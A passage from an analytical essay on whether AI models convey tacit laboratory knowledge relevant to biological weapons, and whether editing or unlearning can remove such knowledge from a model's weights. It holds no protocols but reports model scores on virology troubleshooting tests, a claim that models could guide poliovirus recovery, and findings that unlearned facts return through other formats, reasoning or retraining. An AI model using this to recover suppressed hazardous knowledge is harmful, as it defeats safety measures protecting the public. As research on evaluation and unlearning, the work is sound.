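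Two related tests are more informative. For TroubleshootingBench, PhD scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, changing several steps of any they had adapted from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, describing a realistic mistake and the failure that resulted. ProtocolQA Open-Ended instead introduces glaring errors into common published protocols. Both tests require short written answers. The expert score given for each test is the 80th percentile of the experts' scores.

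| Test | Expert score | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (published protocols) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

GPT-6 Astra beat the expert score on unpublished protocols but scored below it on published ones. If a lack of unwritten knowledge limited models, one would expect the opposite. The experts' results may partly explain this. About four in five of the 12 who took TroubleshootingBench scored below 37%, which suggests that much of what a scientist knows about a protocol is particular to one laboratory and not shared by other experts. The comparison is rough, though, because the two tests used different experts and questions.

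### Whether a written question can test tacit knowledge

An obvious objection to all these tests is that they measure obscure explicit knowledge rather than tacit knowledge. Somebody wrote each question and its answer, so at least one person had already put the knowledge into words. A multiple-choice question can't capture how it feels to use a pipette, and a model could score 100% without improving a novice's manual skill.

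The objection is right about the label, but high scores are still not reassuring. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that a novice who cannot find an experienced colleague would benefit greatly from a model that puts the colleague's knowledge into words. People once needed specialised training before they could get access to dangerous pathogens and start to acquire practical skills, which kept the number of capable people small. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center also expect models to help users make up for a lack of tacit knowledge that used to take decades to acquire.

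OpenAI claims only that the questions are unpublished, so a student may still have mentioned the relevant detail in a thesis or on a forum. The model might also eliminate three implausible options, or work the answer out. A model trained on texts about starter bacteria and about detergents, for example, could infer that badly rinsed jars might spoil yoghurt, even if no yoghurt guide had mentioned it. It would then be stating something that practitioners knew and had never written down, and a developer could not prevent that inference by removing every text that states its conclusion.

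### The dispute over weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues from the history of weapons programmes that access to technology was never their main obstacle. The programmes struggled to build up tacit knowledge, fit the stages of the work together and adapt protocols to their own sites.

Her best example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it at first and took five years to succeed. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the plant took three more years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the original. The Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers'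 help on site.

These were state-backed professionals who already had the documents and the samples, so it is hard to blame a lack of information. Ouagrham-Gormley describes several places where the missing knowledge can lie. Some is personal and partly unconscious, and passes between people who work side by side without their noticing. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team splits up. Some lies in how an organisation arranges its work, and covert programmes do badly here because their precautions against detection also hinder learning.

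The three years of adaptation are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they seem. Presumably nobody at the institute knew how the process would behave at Stepnogorsk before the experiments, so the work produced new knowledge rather than recovering something the designers knew but could not express. An adviser who was good at planning and interpreting experiments might have shortened this work without any tacit knowledge of the plant.

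Writers on both sides cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, though a single case is weak evidence for either. The counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) notes that Aum recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars, yet killed 13 people when it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995. Its attempt to spread anthrax harmed nobody. Olvera attributes this to a lack of experience with the particular steps, but one of the cult's mistakes was to start with a harmless strain, which has little to do with manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* argues instead that Endo, the cult's leading biologist, might have succeeded if an AI assistant had given him tailored instructions and helped with troubleshooting. The reader who criticised Olvera's essay considers Aum a case of "freakish incompetence" that other groups might not repeat.

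In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create false reassurance when they rely on tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on skills that people cannot easily put into words. They call it a mistake to assume that biological weapons require such skills. They list "elements of success" for technical projects, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and argue that a language model can describe these in words. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist without formal expertise who made explosives in 2011 through complex chemical syntheses. They also review past efforts to document how to construct pathogens. They questioned three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering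 live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

The strength of this position is that it needs only one workable route that can be described in words. Failed programmes show that people with documents can fail, but people cannot question a document as they can a model. At Stepnogorsk, the gaps closed once people arrived who could answer questions. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit when scientists work together and talk. A model might supply that part, but not what the visitors demonstrated or did themselves, and her account of Stepnogorsk does not separate what they explained from what they showed or did.

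Brent and McKelvey's own evidence has gaps, however. Their example is a man who made explosives, which does not involve keeping organisms alive and free of contamination, and his success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed. Most importantly, an experiment can fail even when the guidance is accurate. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices cannot recognise errors in a model's advice and that even perfect instructions do not confer skill. The Active Site trial supports her argument, since few novices completed its core tasks even with newer models than Brent and McKelvey used.

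The two sides are also discussing different projects. The Soviet plant was mass-producing a weapon, and Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that every stage after obtaining an agent requires different expertise, whereas Brent and McKelvey's test case ends with a virus in a laboratory. The historical record supports her fairly strongly on large programmes, where organisation matters most. It is a poorer guide to small-scale laboratory work by someone with a capable model, because none of those programmes had one. The recent trials are more relevant to such work, and they suggest that bad planning held novices back, as did their lack of hands-on experience.

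### Which kinds could be in a model's weights

An unlearning method can only remove knowledge that is in the weights, and relational knowledge is the clearest candidate. A model can learn a practitioner's tip that appears anywhere in its training data, although it may not retain one that appears only once. Some tips are hardly more than triples, such as the fact that a certain brand of yoghurt maker runs five degrees cool. A developer can use texts containing such tips as a forget set, though the model might still infer some of the tips.

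Judgement that appears in text without anyone stating it could also be in the weights, as grammar is. It is much harder to collect in a forget set, because no particular sentence contains it. If a single mechanism in Davies's sense produces it, a developer might have a target inside the network and would not necessarily need to describe the mechanism in words. The same mechanism might also be used for harmless troubleshooting, such as working out why yoghurt is runny.

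A model trained only on text cannot acquire somatic knowledge through physical practice. Its weights can contain only descriptions of what skilled people do and notice. Removing these descriptions might slow down a beginner with no teacher, but it would make no difference to someone who already has the skill. However, Olvera notes that engineers can build an expert's feel into an automated laboratory machine as settings, such as how fast it draws up a particular liquid. A model can learn such settings, though Olvera adds that, for now, experts have to recalibrate the machines for each new workflow.

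Collective knowledge includes both what a society or discipline shares and what a single team learns about its own work. Collins doubted that machines could acquire collective knowledge without taking part in a society, and language was a central example. Models that write fluently after training on text make a strict version of that view hard to defend. A model may well have learned what the virology community regards as a convincing result, and it may be able to combine what separate disciplines know. But what the Stepnogorsk team learned about its own plant would be in a model's weights only if someone had written it down or left enough clues for the model to infer it. Otherwise, a developer would have nothing to remove, and an attacker would have to rebuild that knowledge by experiment.

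## Stored content and retrieval machinery in the recall of a single fact

Developers have based editing and unlearning methods on the distinction between stored content and retrieval machinery. More recent experiments suggest that the distinction is only partly right, even for a fact as simple as a country's capital.

### How a model completes "The capital of France is"

Suppose that each word in "The capital of France is" is one token. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, "is", which at first contains nothing about France. In the standard account, "Paris" gets there in three steps:

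1. Early and middle MLP layers add information about France to the vector at "France", such as its capital, language and continent.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "capital of", to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use the relation to pick out the matching attribute from the vector at "France" and add it to the vector at "is".

The weights that add Paris to the vector for France are stored content. The attention heads that carry the relation and extract the attribute are retrieval machinery, because they could also extract Tokyo from the vector for Japan.

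The idea that MLP layers store information owes much to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by Geva, Schuster and colleagues. They described an MLP layer as a memory made of keys and values, unrelated to the keys and values in attention. Each row of the layer's first grid of weights, *W*₁, is a key that responds to some pattern in the text. The matching column of the second grid, *W*₂, is a value that makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 training excerpts that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the excerpts for a key often ended with the same word, while many keys in the upper layers responded to a topic, such as television shows.

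However, a single key-value pair rarely determined the output. A typical text activated hundreds of these pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a way to find which vectors inside a model matter for a particular fact. Causal tracing involves running the model three times on a text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

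- In the clean run, the model works normally and predicts "Seattle". The researcher records every vector.
- In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" at the start, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
- In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but puts back the clean version of one vector, at one position and one layer, and lets the model carry on from there.

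If *P* is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then:

total effect = *P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted)

indirect effect of a vector = *P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted)

A vector with a large indirect effect carries information that the model needs. Meng and colleagues tried this with 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject regained 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Most of this came from MLP layers. Restoring their contribution at that token regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, as one would expect if it delivers the answer there.

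To check whether the MLP weights store facts, they developed an editing method called ROME. It treats *W*₂ in one middle layer as a lookup table that turns an input *k*, representing the subject, into an output *v*, representing what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researcher finds an output *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", then makes a small change to the weights so that the subject's input *k*\* produces it:

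*W*_new = *W*₂ + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

Here *C* is a summary of the inputs that the layer receives from ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to the gap between *v*\* and the old output. The new weights satisfy *W*_new *k*\* = *v*\* and change the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Hase and colleagues found that edits to other layers work about as well, so a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Causal tracing has a similar weakness, because a vector can affect the output by passing on information that other weights supplied. Researchers still use it to decide where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for instance, uses it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

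### How the answer reaches the last position

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) combined the three steps. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, blocking attention between chosen positions to see when the model failed. Stopping the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. This second effect occurred in earlier layers, which suggests that the relation reaches the last position first.

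They then converted the vector at the subject into the 50 words it made most likely. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they switched off early MLP layers at that position, this share fell by about 88%. Switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer then added to the last position a vector whose top word was the model's eventual answer. On average, that word had ranked about 1,000th in the vector at the subject, so attention was selecting one attribute from many. MLP layers added such a vector for only 31.3% of the facts.

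Some attention heads both store facts and retrieve them. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head already linked the subject to the answer. Some heads contained hundreds of these links. A developer therefore cannot separate stored content from retrieval machinery by dividing attention layers from MLP layers.

### Later refinements

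MLP layers also contain retrieval machinery. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. For each of 12 relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, they picked the 3,000 neurons in Llama-2 that best distinguished prompts about that relation from other prompts. They switched these neurons off and tested the model on 50 new facts with the same relation but different subjects. Accuracy fell for most relations, but switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

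Accuracy almost never fell to zero, though, and switching off more neurons lowered it further. Switching off the neurons for a star's constellation also, unexpectedly, made the model worse at saying which continent a landmark is on. In other cases, switching off one relation's neurons made answers about another relation more accurate. The machinery for a relation therefore seems to overlap with other machinery and to have no clear boundary.

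*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* examines how information about the relation reaches the last position. The researchers trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to identify which of five relations a model was about to complete. The probes used what each attention head added just before the answer, and were right up to 91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they could use only what the heads had brought from the subject's position, accuracy fell to about 65%, so a lot of the information about the relation came from elsewhere in the text. These results show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

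The relative importance of MLP and attention layers also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important for storing facts in GPT-style models, but reports that attention plays the larger part in Qwen-based models.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose a more radical alternative, in which the vector for France is already a sum of vectors for attributes such as Paris, French and Europe. The MLP layer then does not need to store any facts about France, only to select the attribute that fits the relation. They prove that a one-layer transformer can hold *R* relations for *N* subjects in this way if its vectors have a length on the order of *R* log *N*. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only a fixed amount to the length.

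Small one-layer models trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects learned this arrangement. The MLP layer was then frozen, and the subjects were given new vectors that encoded an entirely new set of facts. The frozen layer retrieved many of the new facts without retraining, which a table of the old facts could not have done. When the vectors were too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if the model had answered "French" when asked for a country's capital.

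In these toy models, the subjects' vectors hold the content and the MLP layer is the machinery that retrieves it, which is nearly the reverse of the standard account. The evidence from real language models is weaker. Probes can recover many attributes from subjects' vectors, usually most accurately between 50% and 80% of the way through the network, but the standard account also predicts this, because earlier MLP layers would have added the attributes by then.

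### Three tests

Either type of layer can hold content or act as machinery, so it is safer to define content and machinery by what happens when someone interferes with them. This suggests three tests, which researchers could also apply to knowledge that is not a triple.

The selectivity test is whether a researcher can change one item and spare the others, which should be possible if each item has its own stored content. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) did this with small groups of triples in GPT-2. They searched for the fewest weights whose removal would stop the model from completing a chosen group, such as 11 triples connected with buildings. On average they had to remove about 1.4% of the weights they searched. For groups of triples from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, this raised the model's perplexity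 (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 591 on the chosen triples and hardly changed it on others. Removing the same number of weights at random raised it by 24 on the chosen triples and 15 on the others.

A part passes the shared-damage test if damaging it harms many items at once, including items the researcher did not use to find it. Liu and colleagues' experiment meets this condition because the 50 new facts had different subjects. Their comparison with random neurons is also essential, because enough damage anywhere will harm many items.

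The survival test is whether an item can remain in the weights when the model has lost access to it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for naturally occurring cases in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the article's text up to that point, and as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. For example, a model might correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

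The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. In models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tasks, but as known only if it passed all four, which probably exaggerates the gap between the two. The article's text might also have helped a model guess. Still, in multiple-choice form, the models recognised the answers to reversed questions at least about as well as the answers to direct ones, which would be surprising if the facts were missing from their weights.

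### Unlearning aimed at lookup or at extraction

The survival test matters especially for unlearning, because a developer who damages only the machinery may leave the content where someone can recover it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this on three models from the Gemma and Llama families, using facts about which sport each of 1,567 athletes played (basketball, baseball or football).

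They wanted to alter the lookup stage, where the model adds the sport to the athlete's vector. To find it, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the early MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. For comparison, they used causal tracing to choose the parts that most affected the output, and they also tried training all the MLP layers or the whole model. The fine-tuning objective was the same each time, and the main difference was which weights it could change.

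The table gives the results when they tried to make the models forget which athletes play basketball:

| Weights that training could change | Basketball facts, original wording | Basketball facts, multiple choice | Other athletes' sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
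| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |

Training the parts chosen by causal tracing mostly suppressed the answer in one wording, and the models could still pick it from a list. The effect of training the lookup layers carried over to multiple choice much better, but this method worked only modestly better than training the whole model. The multiple-choice score of 11% is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, so the models may partly have learned to avoid the word "basketball" instead of losing the fact.

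In another experiment, Guo and colleagues edited the models to give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained the models on the correct answers for half of these athletes and tested them on the other half, whose sports the models could not have learned from the retraining. As much as 63% of the original knowledge came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After the causal-tracing edits, probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy, which suggests that the content had survived and retraining only had to restore access to it.

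Edits to the whole model, or to randomly chosen parts, resisted retraining nearly as well as edits to the lookup layers, so the experiment is stronger evidence against targeting extraction than for targeting lookup. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to find stored facts, but here it led to extraction. The method ranks parts by their effect on the output, and Guo and colleagues found that it often favoured later layers, which affect the output more directly.

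### One fact in several question formats

Guo and colleagues describe the lookup layers as the source of a fact, so changing those layers should change the answer however someone asks. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* challenges the idea of a single source. The researchers tested 230 facts in six formats, including open questions, gaps to fill, multiple choice and statements to judge true or false. They ran the tests on 105 published copies of OLMo-3-7B, saved during training, to see when each fact appeared in each format.

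If every format draws on the same store, a fact that the model can already give in one format should be available in any other format it has learned to handle. Let *E*(*f*, *t*) be the point in training at which fact *f* first appears in format *t*. The prediction is then:

*E*(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(*E*(*f*, any other format), *E*(*t*))

*E*(*t*) is the point at which the model can give at least a quarter of the facts in format *t*. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that the researchers could test. In a larger model, OLMo-3.1-32B, it failed for 50.3%, although this fell to 33.5% with a stricter criterion for knowing a fact.

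Some of these failures may reflect difficulty rather than separate storage. Recognising Paris in a list takes less knowledge than producing it, so if the fact is weakly stored, the model might pass the first test and fail the second. In line with this, facts the model could pick from a list carried over to most other formats only 3% to 42% of the time, depending on the formats. But difficulty doesn't explain as easily why facts the model could produce carried over only 40% to 90% of the time.

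The researchers also examined four finished models. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that the model needed only for that combination. Their main example is OLMo-2-7B's recall of countries' official languages. Switching off the set for one format cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

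Gemma-2-9B recovered some of the lost accuracy when it reasoned before answering. On questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off a format's own set cut accuracy by between 20% and 72% when the model answered directly, but by between 12% and 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off another format's set cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by between 11% and 31% with reasoning. Reasoning apparently lets the model reach the fact through parts it normally uses for other formats. A developer who tested only direct answers could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the fact.

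### What is left of the distinction for triples

The search rewarded sets of parts that affected one format and penalised any effect on the others, so it would tend to find separate parts and miss shared ones. The results therefore do not imply that a model keeps six complete copies of every fact. The researchers do not claim to know how many sets encode a fact, or that any one set encodes all of it.

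They do have evidence that each set carries much of the necessary information. In the official-language example, they replaced the subject's name with meaningless letters and then restored only the set's activations from a normal run. The models regained 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. But those activations also depend on what earlier layers computed in the normal run, so the set could be relaying an answer from a shared store.

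Guo and colleagues' results suggest that formats share some of the machinery for recall, because their edits to early layers also changed multiple-choice answers. Both findings could be right if early MLP layers add "Paris" to the vector for France whatever the format, and later parts, specific to that fact and one format, bring it to the output. Those later parts would pass the selectivity test, as stored content would, but deleting them would leave the fact available in other formats.

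For triples, the distinction between stored content and retrieval machinery is a reasonable guide to what an intervention has done, but a poor guide to how the network is organised. Researchers can still use the three tests if they try several formats each time, because an edit that looks selective may have changed the model's answer in only one format. A fact that survives an edit is harder to interpret. If it returns in a new format, it may have outlasted damage to the retrieval machinery, or the model may always have had a separate route to it. Instructions are another format, so a model edited to give a new incubation temperature for yoghurt might still give the old one in a recipe.

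## Whether a written protocol can be broken down into facts

If a written protocol is only a collection of facts in a fixed order, a developer could remove it from a model with the methods that work on single facts. But a protocol might contain something that subject-relation-object triples cannot express. Even if triples could express all of it, a model might store it differently from single facts.

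### Writing the yoghurt recipe as triples

*FABLE* (Pallagani, Aydin and colleagues, 2025) defines a procedural text as a goal, a set of steps and an order on those steps. The order may be partial. For example, a cook has to cool the milk before adding the starter, but can take the starter out of the fridge at any point before adding it.

Triples can express all of this. Pareti, Testu and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating Know-How into the Linked Data Cloud*, converted more than 200,000 sets of instructions from the websites wikiHow and Snapguide into linked data, a format for publishing triples on the web. They needed only three relations for the structure: "has step", "has method" (an alternative way of doing something) and "requires" (something that must come first). In this notation, part of the yoghurt recipe would be:

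- (make yoghurt, has step, heat the milk)
- (make yoghurt, has step, cool the milk)
- (make yoghurt, has step, add the starter)
- (cool the milk, requires, heat the milk)
- (add the starter, requires, cool the milk)

Ordinary triples, such as (cool the milk, target temperature, 115°F), can add the quantities. The hot-milk step gets two methods, ten minutes and twenty minutes, to cover the choice between thin and thick yoghurt, and another triple records that the twenty-minute method makes thick yoghurt.

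The list still omits the reason for cooling the milk first, so a cook who relied on it could not tell whether 120°F would work. It also omits how to recognise that the yoghurt has set, and how the quantities depend on one another. The recipe allows 4 to 12 hours because the right time depends on the temperature, the starter and the milk, and a triple that holds a single value cannot express a rule relating several.

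Someone who believes that protocols are just facts can reply by adding more triples, such as (hot milk, kills, starter) or (set yoghurt, acidity, pH 4.6). Trade-offs are harder to capture, though a long enough table of times and temperatures would come close, and these additions have no natural end. Pareti and colleagues call a step primitive if the instructions do not break it down further, and they point out that the reader must already be able to do such a step. Their software could link a step such as "prepare a resume" to a separate guide, but that guide has primitive steps of its own. They also describe a robot that tried to make a pancake from online instructions and needed extra information about the ingredients, including what they looked like and whether they might be in the fridge.

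Having all the steps is also different from being able to use them. Pallagani and colleagues gave three small models complete recipes, travel routes and robot plans, and asked 2,400 questions about how the steps fitted together, such as whether two could happen at the same time or whether a later step still needed a certain ingredient. A general-purpose model and a code model scored close to chance. A model trained to reason before answering did better but took over 20 times as long. Each model had only about 8 billion weights, and today's leading models would presumably do much better. But that improvement would not come from knowing more of the steps, since the small models were given the whole text.

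### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that learning more rules could never close the gap between knowing rules and being able to apply them. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagines a clever chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The pupil can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim at the right moment or can't see how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to apply that one too.

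The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of the argument as three premises that cannot all be true:

- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, meaning a statement that can be true or false.
- Anyone who performs an action uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- To use knowledge of a proposition, a person has to contemplate that proposition.

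Ryle argued that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing propositions. If it did, a cook adding the starter to make yoghurt would have to know a proposition about how to add it, perhaps that the milk should first cool to 115°F, and would have to contemplate that proposition in order to use it. But contemplating is also an action, so the cook would need to know how to do that too. This would mean knowing and contemplating a further proposition, and so on without end, so the cook could never add the starter.

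One can instead reject the premise that using knowledge of a fact requires contemplating a proposition. The philosopher Carl Ginet observed that people leave a room by turning the doorknob without contemplating the proposition that this opens the door. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. In their view, only intentional actions use knowledge of how to do something, so a clown who tumbles on purpose uses it but a clumsy person who trips does not. A person can contemplate a proposition unintentionally, in which case doing so needs no know-how and the regress stops.

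Later philosophers revived the regress without relying on intentional action. A person can be clever or stupid in bringing one maxim to mind instead of another, even unintentionally, and if cleverness requires know-how, the regress starts again. Stanley answered in a later book that automatic mechanisms stop it. *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that such mechanisms cannot adequately explain skilful action.

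A language model has automatic mechanisms of this sort, because it needs no further rule for how to compute the next token. This computation stops the regress, but it is not an item on any list of triples. A model that had stored every line of the yoghurt recipe would still need a mechanism for picking out the line that applies, and deleting lines would not remove that mechanism.

Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, warns that modern writers misread Ryle when they turn his argument into a theory about inner states. Ryle was explaining what people mean when they call an action intelligent. His argument cannot show whether a network stores facts and the ability to use them in different weights.

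### Knowing a fact in a practical way

Stanley and Williamson must also explain the chess pupil, who seems to know all the relevant facts. *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) quotes their full condition, which is that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way *w* such that she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she entertains this "under a practical mode of presentation".

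Stanley and Williamson's account depends heavily on its last clause. If an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully says, "that is a way in which you could swim too", a beginner who believes this knows of a way to swim but would still sink. On their account, the beginner knows the right fact but not in the practical way.

Critics complain that the phrase "practical mode of presentation" is obscure or assumes the know-how it is meant to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing a practical mode of presentation to a computer program. A program divides a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can perform, so anyone who represents a task in this way can do it. On this account, "whisk in the starter" could be part of a practical representation for a cook, but not for a robot that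 has never whisked anything.

The two theories have similar implications for a developer. If Ryle is right, a model's ability to produce and adapt a protocol is not made up of facts, so a method that deletes facts may miss it. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the ability is knowledge of a fact that a triple does not fully capture, because the swimmer and the beginner would get the same triple. Stanley and Williamson's theory is a little more encouraging, since it would at least give developers something to look for, such as a program-like representation of how to make yoghurt. Experiments are needed to find out whether models contain such representations.

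Bzdak cites the case of Henry M., who after brain surgery in 1953 could no longer retain new facts for more than a few minutes but could still learn new skills. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember trying it before. Bzdak concludes that Henry had the know-how without the factual knowledge that Stanley and Williamson say it requires. They could answer that he knew the relevant fact but could not state it, which Bzdak considers unlikely.

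Another of Henry's tests bears more directly on protocols. Over 80 attempts at a maze with ten choices, which he navigated by touch, he became faster but never learned the correct sequence of turns. That sequence is the part of the task most like a protocol, and he was as unable to learn it as he was to learn new facts. Brains are a poor guide to transformers, but the case makes it easier to imagine a model that loses a written procedure and keeps the skill that went with it.

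### Changing a fact and asking for a procedure

In *SCEDIT*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing a single fact in a model also changes the instructions that depend on it. They call these instructions scripts and limit them to nine short steps. In one example, they edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then ask how a Chinese traveller can get there. The script should now include booking a flight to Rome.

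To score this automatically, they had GPT-4 write a script based on the old fact, and cut it off just before the old answer appeared. The edited model then saw the question and the first few steps, ending with "Buy a flight ticket to". Their main measures compare the probabilities of the new and old answers:

- Efficacy success is the share of edits for which *P*(new | bare prompt) > *P*(old | bare prompt), where the bare prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in".
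- Script-based efficacy success is the share of script prompts for which *P*(new | script prompt) > *P*(old | script prompt).
- Script-based neighbour success is the share of script prompts about related but unedited facts, such as the location of the Louvre, for which the model still prefers the correct answer.

They also used real changes recorded in Wikipedia. For these, they measured bleedover, the average fall in the probability of the correct answer to questions about similar facts.

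The table gives the results for Llama 3 on invented changes. ROME edits one layer, as in Meng and colleagues' work, and MEMIT extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers. The prompt method states the new fact before each question without changing the weights.

| Method | New answer preferred, bare fact | New answer preferred, in a script | Related facts kept, in a script |
|---|---|---|---|
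| No edit | 7.3% | 9.2% | 92.5% |
| MEMIT | 98.6% | 58.9% | 92.1% |
| ROME | 99.95% | 90.2% | 75.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 98.8% | 8.4% |
| Prompt | 92.3% | 77.0% | 56.5% |

MEMIT looks almost perfect when judged on the bare fact, but the model still preferred the old answer in about two out of five scripts. Across all the methods and models, success in scripts was on average 27% lower than success on reworded versions of the bare prompt, a similar measure that Meng and colleagues had introduced. ROME did much better in scripts, so the loss is not inevitable, but ROME also disturbed more of the related facts. Fine-tuning disturbed nearly all of them.

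The script prompts may have favoured the old answer, because GPT-4 wrote them with that answer in mind. The researchers removed scripts that gave it away, for example by mentioning Stuttgart when the edit changed the maker of a Porsche. The unedited models also preferred the new answer slightly more often in scripts than after the bare prompt. This is evidence against a strong bias, but a preference between two answers is too crude a measure to rule one out.

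Another possibility is that edited models have difficulty with scripts mainly because scripts are longer and more varied than the prompts used for editing, rather than because they describe procedures. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which edits also weakened when models were asked natural questions or answered freely.

The models did worse still when they had to write the whole script. GPT-4 rated how well each script fitted the new fact, from 1 to 7. On Llama 3, ROME averaged 4.32 and MEMIT 3.67. A script that mentioned neither the old answer nor the new one got 3, so MEMIT's average was only a little better than the score for avoiding the subject. One ROME edit was meant to change a mathematician's native language from Dutch to English. The probability measures all looked good, but the model wrote a script that gave the language as Arabic.

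These edits are incomplete by the standard of *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which defines a successful edit as one that also changes every answer that logically depends on the fact.

Li and colleagues edited only facts, and they acknowledge that their editing methods still work on triples. They did not try to make a model forget that the milk must cool before the starter goes in, or to replace one step with another. Their results suggest that the steps can survive a change to a fact inside them, since scripts written after MEMIT edits scored 6.54 out of 7 for being logically possible to carry out, compared with 6.74 before editing. This could mean that a model fills facts into a procedure as it writes, or that it stores the procedure and the edit changed one detail.

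### Editing a passage of text

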